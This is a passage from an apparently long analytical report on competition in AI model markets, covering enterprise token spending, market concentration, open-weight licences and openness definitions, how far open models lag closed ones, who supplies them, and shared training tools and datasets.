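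The example above assumes a market of 10^15 tokens, which is now far too small. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another Chinese account of Menlo's survey, puts enterprise use of open-weight models at about 2.9 × 10^15 tokens a month in September 2026. Since these models had 19 percent of all tokens, the total was about 15 × 10^15 a month, or 1.8 × 10^17 a year. At that volume, a $1 billion training bill adds half a cent per million tokens if one firm makes all the sales, and about five cents if ten firms share them equally. The average costs are then $1.005 and $1.05, so the monopolist has almost no advantage.

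But the cost of staying at the frontier has grown too. If OpenAI again used half of its computing for research and training, the $50 billion it planned to spend in 2026 included about $25 billion of fixed costs. The number of developers a market can support is roughly the revenue left after running costs, divided by what each developer has to spend:

n = (p − c) × Q / F

In Menlo's figures, the average price per million tokens is $0.70 for closed models and $0.13 for open-weight models. Competition keeps the open-weight price fairly close to the cost of running a model, so it can be used to estimate c. That gives closed models a margin of $0.57 per million tokens. At the September rate, they process about 1.5 × 10^17 tokens a year, which leaves about $85 billion after running costs. This is enough for three developers spending $25 billion each, but not for four. If staying competitive cost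 only $5 billion, the same amount would support about 17.

These numbers are rough. The result would be lower if closed models cost more to run than open-weight ones, as they may, and higher if it included OpenAI's income from consumer subscriptions. The calculation still suggests why a bigger market may not have more sellers. Developers decide how much to spend on training, and when revenue grows, the leaders can spend more to stay ahead. By 岳's account, Menlo estimated that the industry was spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models in 2026, compared with $176.8 billion of enterprise spending on using AI. If the leaders keep reinvesting at that rate, growth alone will not make room for more sellers at the frontier.

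The assumption that running costs are low is also only partly true. Each answer costs little, but the total is substantial because serving customers takes about as much of OpenAI's computing as research and training do. This weakens the comparison with water pipes, since a developer needs many more chips to double its sales.

### Which sellers have entered

Demirer and colleagues offer the most detailed test of whether newcomers can enter the market, using public data from the OpenRouter marketplace and company-level records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Between January and December 2025, the number of model makers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 and the number of models from 253 to 651.

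Almost all the new makers released open-weight models. By December there were 75 makers of open models and ten makers of closed ones, and the number of closed makers had not changed since April. The counts are cumulative, so a company stays in the total after it stops releasing models, and some of the makers only modified other developers' work. The doubling shows that many organisations can put a usable model on the market, but it is weak evidence that they can pay for frontier training.

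Demirer and colleagues found that open models were 87 to 90 percent cheaper than closed models, after adjusting for benchmark scores, age, context length (how much text a model can take in) and whether they were reasoning models. One reason is competition among hosts, although this varied widely, with at least ten providers each for 14 open models and only one each for 137 others. In an average week, providers changed the price on 10.5 percent of open-model traffic, compared with 0.9 percent for closed models. Closed models usually kept their launch price and cost the same from every cloud company that carried them.

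Open models took less than half of the traffic, although they would have taken most of it if buyers chose only by price and benchmark score. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that open models' share of tokens was consistently below 30 percent, but later in the paper they describe a peak of 45 percent in August 2025 and a fall to 25 percent by December. The lower account fits better with another analysis of OpenRouter, discussed below, which found a share of 15 to 30 percent between May and September.

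### Changes of leader and loyal customers

First-mover advantages look weak in these data. Anthropic had about half of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025. Google then overtook it with just over 40 percent, and xAI took the lead after releasing a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in late August. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 percent of use, and none of them existed in February.

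But each new leader was an established developer with a lot of money. Concentration was also much higher within particular kinds of work than across the whole platform. Programming, health and marketing each had an HHI between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation was close to 8,000, equivalent to two firms with shares of 89 and 11 percent, so a company can have several competitors overall and still face very little competition for a given task.

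Customers of one developer often move to its next model without considering another's. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and the other leading models barely lost traffic. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seemed to attract new use without taking much from other models. Demirer and colleagues compared usage before and after each release, so another event at the same time could have affected the results. Still, the Claude pattern is what one would expect if customers see the models as different products and don't simply look for the cheapest adequate one.

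Multi-homing, the use of several competing vendors at once, would make it easier for a new seller to win business. On Azure, the share of companies using more than one model rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these companies used a single model for over 90 percent of their usage, and Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation. But they counted models rather than vendors, and nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. Their count would therefore include a company that used two OpenAI models, but miss one that used an OpenAI model through Azure and an Anthropic model through Amazon.

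Wang and colleagues asked about families of models instead and got a very different result. Of the large companies they surveyed, 81 percent had three or more families in testing or production, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. Testing a model costs little, so a company could do this and still depend heavily on one supplier. A newcomer can apparently get a trial at many large companies, but winning most of their work is harder.

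### Whether model makers are taking over the products built on them

In 2025 the evidence went against this part of Vipra and Korinek's argument. Tully and colleagues estimated that startups earned 63 percent of AI application revenue, up from 36 percent a year before. They credited the coding startup Cursor's success against Microsoft's GitHub Copilot partly to Cursor's freedom to offer any developer's model as soon as it came out. Cursor benefited from depending on outside suppliers because those suppliers were competing.

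A year later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69 percent of all enterprise spending on using AI, up from 50 percent, according to Menlo's 2026 estimates. That spending includes finished applications as well as API access, which is why their share is lower than the 95 percent they held of API spending. Coding was the largest application market, and *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reported that two companies held 70 percent of it.

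Market shares don't show how companies won them. A developer may sell the best coding assistant because it understands its own model best or because it gives competitors worse terms, and only the latter is the abuse Vipra and Korinek feared. Cursor has become less dependent on developers that compete with it. 观察者网 reports that Cursor built on a Chinese open-weight model, with the inference provider Fireworks supplying computing for reinforcement learning. Few companies have done the same. In Menlo's survey, only 10 percent of AI developers did any post-training of their own in 2026, up from 6 percent, and 91 percent of those relied on an outside partner.

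### Why buyers pay more for closed models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) tries to put a value on the preference for closed models. It combines OpenRouter's daily prices and token counts from May to September 2025 with public benchmark scores. Closed models had about 80 percent of the tokens and 96 percent of the revenue, and cost roughly six times as much as open models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the open models people used scored about 90 percent as high as the closed ones.

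Some closed models were worse and more expensive than an available open one. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science test by 75 percent to 67 percent, and on a coding test by 52 percent to 46 percent. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 had far more users.

Nagle and Yue simulated what would happen if buyers stopped making such choices. For each week and each closed model, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher, and moved all of the closed model's traffic to it. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among several suitable open models. Simulated spending on OpenRouter fell by 57 to 80 percent, with a median of 70.6 percent. They applied the median to an estimated $35.1 billion market to get their headline figure of $24.8 billion in forgone savings for 2025.

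The percentage is more reliable than the dollar amount. By Nagle and Yue's preferred estimate, OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market, so the dollar amount depends on whether its users resemble everyone else, as well as on the size of the market. They projected a market of $35.1 billion from Menlo's mid-year survey. Three weeks after their draft, Menlo estimated that businesses had spent $12.5 billion on model APIs in the whole of 2025. With a market of that size, the dollar amount would be $8.8 billion. Nagle and Yue's two other methods, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, gave larger markets of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion, so the dollar amount is very uncertain.

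Some of the saving does not require open models, because some users of expensive closed models could switch to cheaper closed ones. Nagle and Yue also ran the simulation in reverse, moving users of open models to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. Spending rose by only 1 to 3.5 percent of OpenRouter's revenue, partly because developers such as Google sell small closed models very cheaply.

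Nagle and Yue list possible reasons for the preference, including switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, and do not claim that buyers are irrational. They cannot separate these reasons with their data, though other evidence helps a little.

The technical difficulty of switching is unlikely to explain much on OpenRouter, where a user can reach every model through the same API. Customers still have to rewrite prompts and retest their products, which may matter more at large companies. Wang and colleagues found that many OpenAI customers kept using older models that worked well enough.

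In 2025, American enterprises were very reluctant to use Chinese models, which made up about 1 percent of their API use and a tenth of their open-model use. By September 2026, Chinese models had 89 percent of spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi alone had 61 percent, while Meta's Llama had 7 percent. Because the reluctance faded so quickly, it cannot be the main reason closed models have kept their lead.

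That leaves differences in quality that benchmarks miss, and these probably matter a lot. The 17-point gap that Epoch AI found between two models with similar index scores is one example. Demand for Claude 3.7 also stayed high after the better-scoring Claude 4 came out, which suggests that users valued something the tests did not measure. Spending in 2026 supports this explanation, because buyers put most of their new money into closed models even as open models got cheaper. Open models' average price fell by about two thirds in a year and their share of enterprise tokens rose from 11 to 19 percent, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent.

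The quality of the best models only partly explains why customers pay extra for closed ones. In December 2025, many were paying extra for closed models well below the frontier. Nine tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter that month came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on an index where the best model scored above 0.7.

### What OpenRouter leaves out

Agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, overtook human users on OpenRouter in February 2026. Their use then grew 37-fold, and they accounted for 80 percent of tokens by Menlo's November report. An agent can send requests all day, so a few busy applications can now change a model's share of tokens more than thousands of people typing questions can. This makes token shares an even poorer guide to how many customers a developer has.

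OpenRouter has never been a typical sample of the market. Its customers are mostly app developers and startups, and programming made up nearly half of its use in late 2025. Large companies often buy directly from a model maker or cloud provider. Azure's model service alone processed about as many tokens in the second quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did in the whole year. OpenRouter's data also excludes models that companies run on their own machines. Those models must be open-weight unless the company made them or has a special licence.

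xAI shows how misleading the platform can be. It led OpenRouter in the autumn of 2025, but Tully and colleagues did not even name it among the smaller suppliers in their enterprise survey that November. Nagle and Yue argue that the sample makes their conclusion stronger, since people who choose a marketplace of many models should be unusually willing to try open ones. That is plausible for customers who buy through an API. It does not settle how much use of open models goes unrecorded on private machines.

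### Entry at the frontier and below it

Vipra and Korinek's forecast of a concentrated frontier with busy competition behind it has held up well, but the stronger idea of a natural monopoly has not so far. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Menlo's figures within two years, and Google's share fell from 21 to 9 percent in the year to September 2026, although Google owns more AI chips than any other company. Being able to train a frontier model does not guarantee sales, and no company's early lead has protected it for long. However, this competition has been among companies that could already afford to take part.

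Entering the market below the frontier is much easier but earns little. Menlo's price and volume figures imply that enterprises were spending about $4.5 billion a year on open models in September 2026, including about $4 billion on Chinese ones. In the same survey, the figure for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is $122.7 billion, roughly thirty times as much. Moonshot, DeepSeek and the other Chinese makers receive only part of the $4 billion, because American inference providers can often run their models and keep the revenue. These figures exclude sales inside China, so they understate the companies' total earnings, but they suggest that foreign business customers are not yet paying Chinese developers anything close to the cost of a training programme on the American scale.

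Developers below the frontier limit how long the leaders can profit from each model. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, partly because open models reached that level and many providers competed to run them. A leader can charge a high price for an ability only until cheaper models match it, so it has to keep paying to train new models to protect its margin. This also makes it more expensive to join the leaders, because a newcomer has to pay for one frontier model and then for its successors.

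## What open-weight models release, who makes them and how far behind they are

Cheaper models limit a leader's profits only if somebody releases them. Much of the pressure on those profits comes from open-weight models, which developers often call "open source" even when they withhold the training data and code. The licence and the materials released determine what a recipient can do with such a model, and its usefulness also depends on how far it trails the best closed models.

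### Degrees of openness

In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) kept the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. These are often called fully open models, and they include the OLMo family, which Lambert helped build, and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi are only open-weight. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not all of it.

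The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has maintained the usual definition of open-source software since 1998, has a separate standard for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, so the developer has to supply the weights, the code and "data information". According to BigDATAwire (2024), the code covers everything from filtering the data to running the finished model. Data information is a description of the training data that would let a skilled person build a roughly equivalent system, but the developer does not have to supply the data itself.

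The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not require developers to release the full training dataset, partly for legal reasons. All Things Open explains that copyright exceptions in the European Union let developers train on some material that they may not redistribute. Requiring the full dataset would exclude models trained on that material or on medical records. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OSI argues that this requirement would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

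Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that the training data is a neural network's source code, since it is how developers program the model. The comparison is weaker when the aim is to change a model's behaviour, because people usually do that by fine-tuning the weights, which doesn't require the original data. But checking whether a model learned from a particular book does require the data, because a description of it can't be searched line by line.

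| What the developer provides | Run | Fine-tune | Audit | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access only | On the developer's terms | Only if the developer offers it | Outputs | No |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Outputs and internal workings | No |
| Weights, code and data information | Yes | Yes | Also the training method | Roughly, with similar data |
| Weights, code and data | Yes | Yes | Also the data itself | Yes, with enough chips |

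The table assumes that the licence allows these uses. A developer could publish all of its data and still fail the OSI definition by forbidding some uses of the model.

An auditor who has only a model's weights can repeat a test many times on an unchanged model and examine its internal calculations. The Open Source Initiative points out that the weights alone are not enough to replicate the model's development. Without the training code or checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), auditors struggle to find out when a bias appeared. They also can't search the training data for public benchmark questions, so they can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorisation.

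Retraining also takes chips. At the rental prices used earlier, repeating the final run of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 would cost less than $1 million, compared with $40 million to $80 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Even running a large model can be expensive. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each. Holding them in memory would take four of the eight-chip servers Meta used for Llama, although a more compact number format would reduce this.

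Few well-known models meet the OSI standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none came with the data information that OSI's AI definition requires. Mozilla favours open AI, so it had no reason to make these releases look worse. Confusingly, the report prints this result beside OSI's ten criteria for software, which do not mention training data.

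Mozilla's finding applies only to those sixteen releases. The same report describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released the weights, data and training code. Fully open models like this one have mattered more to researchers than to businesses. None of the fully open models in Lambert's lecture appears on his separate timeline of 18 key open-weight releases between February 2023 and August 2026.

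### What the licences allow

Lambert divides licences into permissive and custom. A permissive licence lets recipients use, modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, while Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. Programmers have used both for software for decades. In 2025 the Linux Foundation introduced another, OpenMDW, which covers weights, data and code together.

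Custom licences add conditions, often a revenue threshold. Companies need a separate agreement to use MiniMax M3 once their revenue passes $20 million a year. Lambert's lecture describes a $20 million threshold for inference services using Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Spark Open, but his article *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) puts the Muse threshold at $20 million a month across the company's entire business. Developers use these thresholds to get a share of what inference providers earn from their models. GLM-5.3 instead requires a security review for companies above $10 billion.

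Some licences also require branding. Products that use Llama 4 must display "Built with Llama", and models derived from it must have "Llama" in their names. Products that use Kimi K3 must show its name in their interface if they have more than 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Lambert says almost nobody complies with such rules.

Other conditions restrict what people may do with a model. Llama, Muse and MiniMax M3 come with acceptable-use policies, and the terms for the first three generations of Gemma allowed Google to restrict use remotely. These rules conflict with the OSI definition, which requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so Muse Spark Open would fail it even if Meta published all its data. Meta also applies its conditions to the model's outputs, so a company that used Muse to write training examples for another model could not be sure which terms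 applied to the result.

Courts have tested few of these conditions. Lambert expects many people to ignore the Muse licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He thinks licences have not so far determined which models people adopt. In September 2026, most enterprise spending on open models went to Kimi, despite its revenue limit. This is only weak support for his view, because the limit mainly affects companies selling inference and so would not have affected most of Kimi's users.

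A developer can also change its terms from one version to the next. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026 and put GLM-5.3 under a custom licence in August. Google moved Gemma from a custom licence to Apache 2.0.

### How to measure the lag

The lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a score and the first open-weight model to match it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time.

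Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Its score was 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on September 1. By December 3 the lag was 93 days. Kimi had not got any worse, but 29 days had passed without a better open model. In general,

lag on a given day = that day − the day a closed model first reached the best open score

The lag therefore grows by one day every day and drops when a better open model comes out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. If no other open model overtook it before K3.1 Pro came out, the lag rose to about 200 days and then fell to 64 with that release. It would have averaged about 150 days over those months, much longer than at either release. Raschka's figures for other models at release range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Ergo, with DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

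This kind of lag shows how long open models took to match earlier closed models. Kimi's lag depends only on the date a closed model passed 337, so it did not change even though Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top closed score to 368 by December 3. Nobody will know how long open models take to reach 368 until one does. Raschka's lag also leaves out private models, as the seven-month gap between American and Chinese models did.

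Averages over several months depend less on which day is chosen. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months, or about 7 points on its capabilities index. The May 2026 estimate of four months, given earlier, corresponds to 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The increase is too small to show a trend by itself.

How much a few months matter depends on how quickly models improve. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months and found that the length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. Then

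2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74,

so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one could. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours, which would put an open model at about seven. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified one. It still suggests that customers with short tasks lose little by using an open model, while those with tasks of eight to 12 hours have a reason to pay more.

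### Public tests and private ones

Open models are further behind on tests whose questions developers have not seen. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks put the lag at about four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. It used about 110 measurements of the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, usually a multiple of 5 percent, and an open model doing the same. For example, DeepSeek-R1 passed several scores 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview first passed them in September 2024, which matches Raschka's figure for R1. The gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has since widened on both kinds of test.

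One explanation is that developers of open models train on public questions or very similar tasks. But some of the difference may come from the testing. Testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside inference providers that promise not to store data, and a faulty setup at a provider can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised closed models' scores. Either problem would make the estimated lag of eight to ten months too high.

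Amazon published a more recent comparison when it released Ergo on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo and its competitors on public benchmarks and on private tasks from Amazon's businesses, including retail and chip design. It did not train Ergo on data from the private tasks. The table includes GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, for comparison with an older closed model.

| Test | Access | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
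|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 69.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Public | 29.3 | 31.5 | 62.3 | 9.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Public | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 6.3 |
| AI SWE | Private | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Private | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 7.3 |

The open models Ergo and Kimi both beat Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering. On AI SWE, Amazon's private set of software tasks, Opus scored 20 points more than Ergo and 27 more than Kimi. A buyer who looked only at the public test would have concluded that the open models had overtaken Opus.

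Amazon ran most of these tests itself, and outsiders can't check the private tasks. Ergo's lead over Kimi on those tasks may partly reflect Amazon's familiarity with its own kind of work. Opus's lead over Ergo is more believable, because Amazon had little to gain from making its new model look worse at launch.

Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus scored about twice as high as either open model on FrontierSWE v2, which is public. DeepSWE seems to distinguish poorly between strong models, since GPT-5.5 came within about two points of Opus 5.5 there but was 30 points behind on AI SWE. A useful test therefore has to be unfamiliar and also hard enough to separate strong models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades code by whether a project's maintainers would accept it, and open models, especially Western ones, also had a lot of room for improvement on that test.

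A 20-point gap can correspond to a lag of only months. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on AI SWE, so closed models probably first reached Ergo's score after April 2026, which was a little over seven months before Ergo's release. The lag would then be shorter than that, which is consistent with Raschka's figure of 175 days. The gap in points is large because closed models improved so much in those months.

The size of the gap also varies with the kind of work. According to Mozilla's report, Kimi K3 ranked first for website code in a contest where developers rated models without knowing which was which. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. The general lag is therefore a poor guide to any one ability, such as finding exploitable software flaws.

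### Who supplies open-weight models

The main suppliers of open-weight models used to be Western. All four 2023 models on Lambert's timeline came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Of the ten since January 2025, nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. The leading Chinese suppliers are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese developers made seven of them.

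American companies became more competitive that autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, and the startup Reflection announced its first model, Beam. Lambert wrote that without these two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. In December Ergo became the leading American open-weight model, with a score of 323 on Raschka's scale. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days before December 3, so Ergo was about three months further behind than Kimi.

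The differences among the Western models are also large. Ergo scored 65.4 on AI SWE, compared with 39.4 for Mistral Large 4, 28.1 for Muse Spark Open, 26.4 for Beam and 4.1 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A customer with difficult work may therefore have fewer alternatives than a long list of suppliers suggests.

Lambert found that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese models of the same size and performance. But most enterprise spending on open models went to Chinese models in September 2026, probably because no Western model was as good. Some of that spending could move to Ergo if it proves nearly as good as Kimi in practice. Amazon reports that Ergo finished AI SWE tasks in two thirds of the time and at about 10 percent lower cost.

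### Meta's changes of policy

A supplier of open-weight models can change course quickly, as Meta has. It released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, Llama 3 and 3.1 in 2024, and Llama 4 in April 2025. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. Meta later released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, and then of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion.

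Meta did not go back to releasing its best model. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 of Muse Spark with extra safety training, although Meta already had version 1.3. A few days earlier, Meta had also launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, but did not release its weights. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, was the largest model Meta had described, and anyone could download it.

Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but it too holds some back. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as API-only. Counting the companies that release weights therefore overstates how many of their best models have open weights.

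### Why companies give weights away

A company may profit from giving a model away if it sells something that customers use with the model. Economists call such products complements, and making one cheaper tends to increase demand for the other. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and in 2024 it said that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped that developers would build an ecosystem around Llama, as they had around Linux.

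Amazon's complement is cloud computing. Its cloud service, AWS, charges $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written to run Ergo, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). AWS already offered more than 100 open-weight models, but Ergo is the first that Amazon built from scratch. Other companies may host Ergo too, because the licence lets them run, modify and redistribute it for free, subject to an acceptable-use policy. But Amazon has an advantage in its own chips. Its new Trainium3SR system generates 2,200 tokens a second with Ergo, about 5.5 times the normal speed on AWS.

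Amazon also had customers asking for an open-weight model, particularly one from an American provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Developers without a cloud business have fewer ways to earn money from open-weight models. They can sell access through their own API, but they compete with every other company that hosts the model, which is why Moonshot wants a share of the larger hosts' revenue.

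Wide use may also help a developer improve its next model, since outsiders report faults in the current one and publish ways to fine-tune it. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate how much this helps. They scored 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI on six aspects of openness, such as weights, licence and data, and averaged the scores into an index with a maximum of 1. They measured adoption by counting the developers on Hugging Face who built on each model each month between July 2023 and October 2025.

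Their first result concerns adoption. Holding price, maker, date and some other factors constant, they estimated the effect of openness on a model's adoption (on a logarithmic scale) as

6.453 − 14.923 × quality,

where quality is a benchmark score between 0 and 1. The median was 0.169, which gives a clearly positive effect. Above about 0.43 the effect becomes negative, and the best model in the sample had a quality of 0.575. So greater openness went with more adoption for weak models but with less for the strongest. Jamison and Yu suggest that most developers can't afford to run a large model themselves, and so have less use for its openness.

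They also found that having 100 more developers build on a model was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in its successor's quality. This would be a large benefit, but the estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

To compare benefits with costs, Jamison and Yu assumed that each company opens its model up to the point where a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in:

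cost of a little more openness = short-term benefit + long-term benefit

One estimate is that short-term benefits cover less than half the cost, and that the long-term value of a better next model accounts for most of the rest. Alibaba's Qwen was the only model family with a statistically significant short-term gain.

The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, because Jamison and Yu had no direct data on what openness costs. They chose the cost figures that best fitted the companies' actual decisions, assuming that each adopter was worth 2.5 units in the short term. The next step of the calculation put that value at only 0.03, and when they repeated both steps with the new value, the results did not converge. The method would also count prestige or government encouragement as a long-term benefit if either followed the same pattern. The estimate therefore gives some support to the idea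 that quick profits do not explain open releases, but it is weak evidence of how large the other motives are.

If companies release weights mainly for future gains, they may stop when they expect those gains to shrink. Jamison and Yu also found that models near the frontier tended to be less open. An open developer that catches up with the leaders can earn more by charging for access, so it might stop releasing its weights.

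### What would happen if a few suppliers stopped

Downloaded weights keep working after a developer stops releasing new ones. But if nobody else released a better open model, open models would fall another year behind for every year that closed models kept improving. Closed developers could then keep prices for each new ability high for longer.

A recent American rule could slow several suppliers at once. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who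 say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Chinese labs also face pressure over distillation, the training of models on a stronger model's outputs.

Slower releases would lengthen the lag. If Moonshot were the only supplier and each new model came out 64 days behind, as K3.1 Pro did, the lag would reach about eight months just before the next model with releases every six months, and 14 months with yearly releases. These figures may be too low, since a developer with fewer chips would probably also be further behind at each release.

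Other suppliers would limit the damage. On December 3, 2026, a customer without access to Kimi could have used Ergo, which was 84 days further behind. Before October, losing the Chinese models would have done far more damage, because the best Western alternatives were weak. But the new American supply is only weeks old. Amazon may keep releasing weights as long as this helps it sell cloud computing, though weaker Chinese competition would put less pressure on it to release its best models.

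If a supplier stopped, how well others could carry on would depend on what it had released. Anyone with Kimi's weights could keep fine-tuning them within the licence, but would need their own chips, data and experiments to train a successor from scratch.

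## How shared tools, datasets and model outputs spread capability

Most of the software a team needs to train its own model is free, anyone can download trillions of tokens of training text, and existing models can generate more examples. These resources make a capable model cheaper to build. But the leading developers can use them too, so followers catch up only where they gain more than the leaders do.

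### Software for training and running models

A training framework handles the calculations that all neural networks have in common. In PyTorch, the most popular one, a programmer describes a model in ordinary Python code. PyTorch runs the operations on the chips, records them, and works backwards through the record to calculate how changing each parameter would change the model's error. Without a framework, a team would have to derive the formulas for that calculation and program them itself.

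Training a large model also requires a distributed-training library, which divides the work among many chips. Training takes much more memory than inference because the algorithm stores extra numbers for every parameter. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with two for inference, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6.5 terabytes before processing any text. Microsoft's DeepSpeed spreads these numbers across the chips, and Nvidia's Megatron-LM splits individual layers across several chips.

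Reinforcement-learning libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL and ByteDance's verl coordinate the model's attempts, the scoring and the training, and load the updated weights before each new round.

A serving engine runs the finished model for many users at once. While a model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for all the text so far, and these can fill a chip's memory. Kwon and colleagues (2023), who built the engine vLLM at the University of California, Berkeley, found that earlier systems used only 20 to 38 percent of the memory they set aside for these results. Because vLLM assigns memory in small blocks as the answer grows, it handled two to four times as much traffic on the same hardware. SGLang, another popular engine, reuses stored results when several requests begin with the same text.

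Developers of both open and closed models depend on this software. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard framework in 2020, and xAI used SGLang to serve Grok 2. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it trained with PyTorch and had built its serving engine from a copy of vLLM. Google trains Gemini with its own framework, JAX, which it also publishes.

Large companies pay for much of the work on shared tools. Meta created PyTorch and in 2022 transferred it to a new foundation within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had seats on the new foundation's first governing board. vLLM and DeepSpeed joined that foundation in 2025, while Nvidia still runs Megatron-LM itself. Several of these companies sell chips or cloud computing, so they benefit when more people can train and run models.

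These tools save a newcomer years of engineering, but they don't supply the chips or the staff to keep a large cluster working. They also do little to narrow the gap with the leaders, because a better serving engine cuts everyone's costs.

### Open datasets and the websites that restrict crawling

Most open text datasets begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of web pages and publishes the results. The raw pages are full of menus, advertisements, spam and repeated text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo et al., 2024) describes how Hugging Face turned 96 of these crawls into a training set. The company extracted the main text from each page, blocked unwanted sites, kept only English and removed obviously poor text, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates reduced this to 20 trillion, and more quality filters reduced it to 15 trillion, about as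 much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Some of the choices were hard to predict. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all the crawls together, but a model trained on the result did no better than one trained without this step. In one old crawl, removing duplicates this way had deleted 90 percent of the text, and the deleted text was better than what remained. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately worked. Anyone who downloads FineWeb benefits from these experiments without having to repeat them.

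To test stricter filtering of FineWeb, the researchers also had Llama 3 grade about 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and used it to select 1.3 trillion tokens. Small models trained on this educational subset scored 37 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 33 percent for models trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb text. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 percent.

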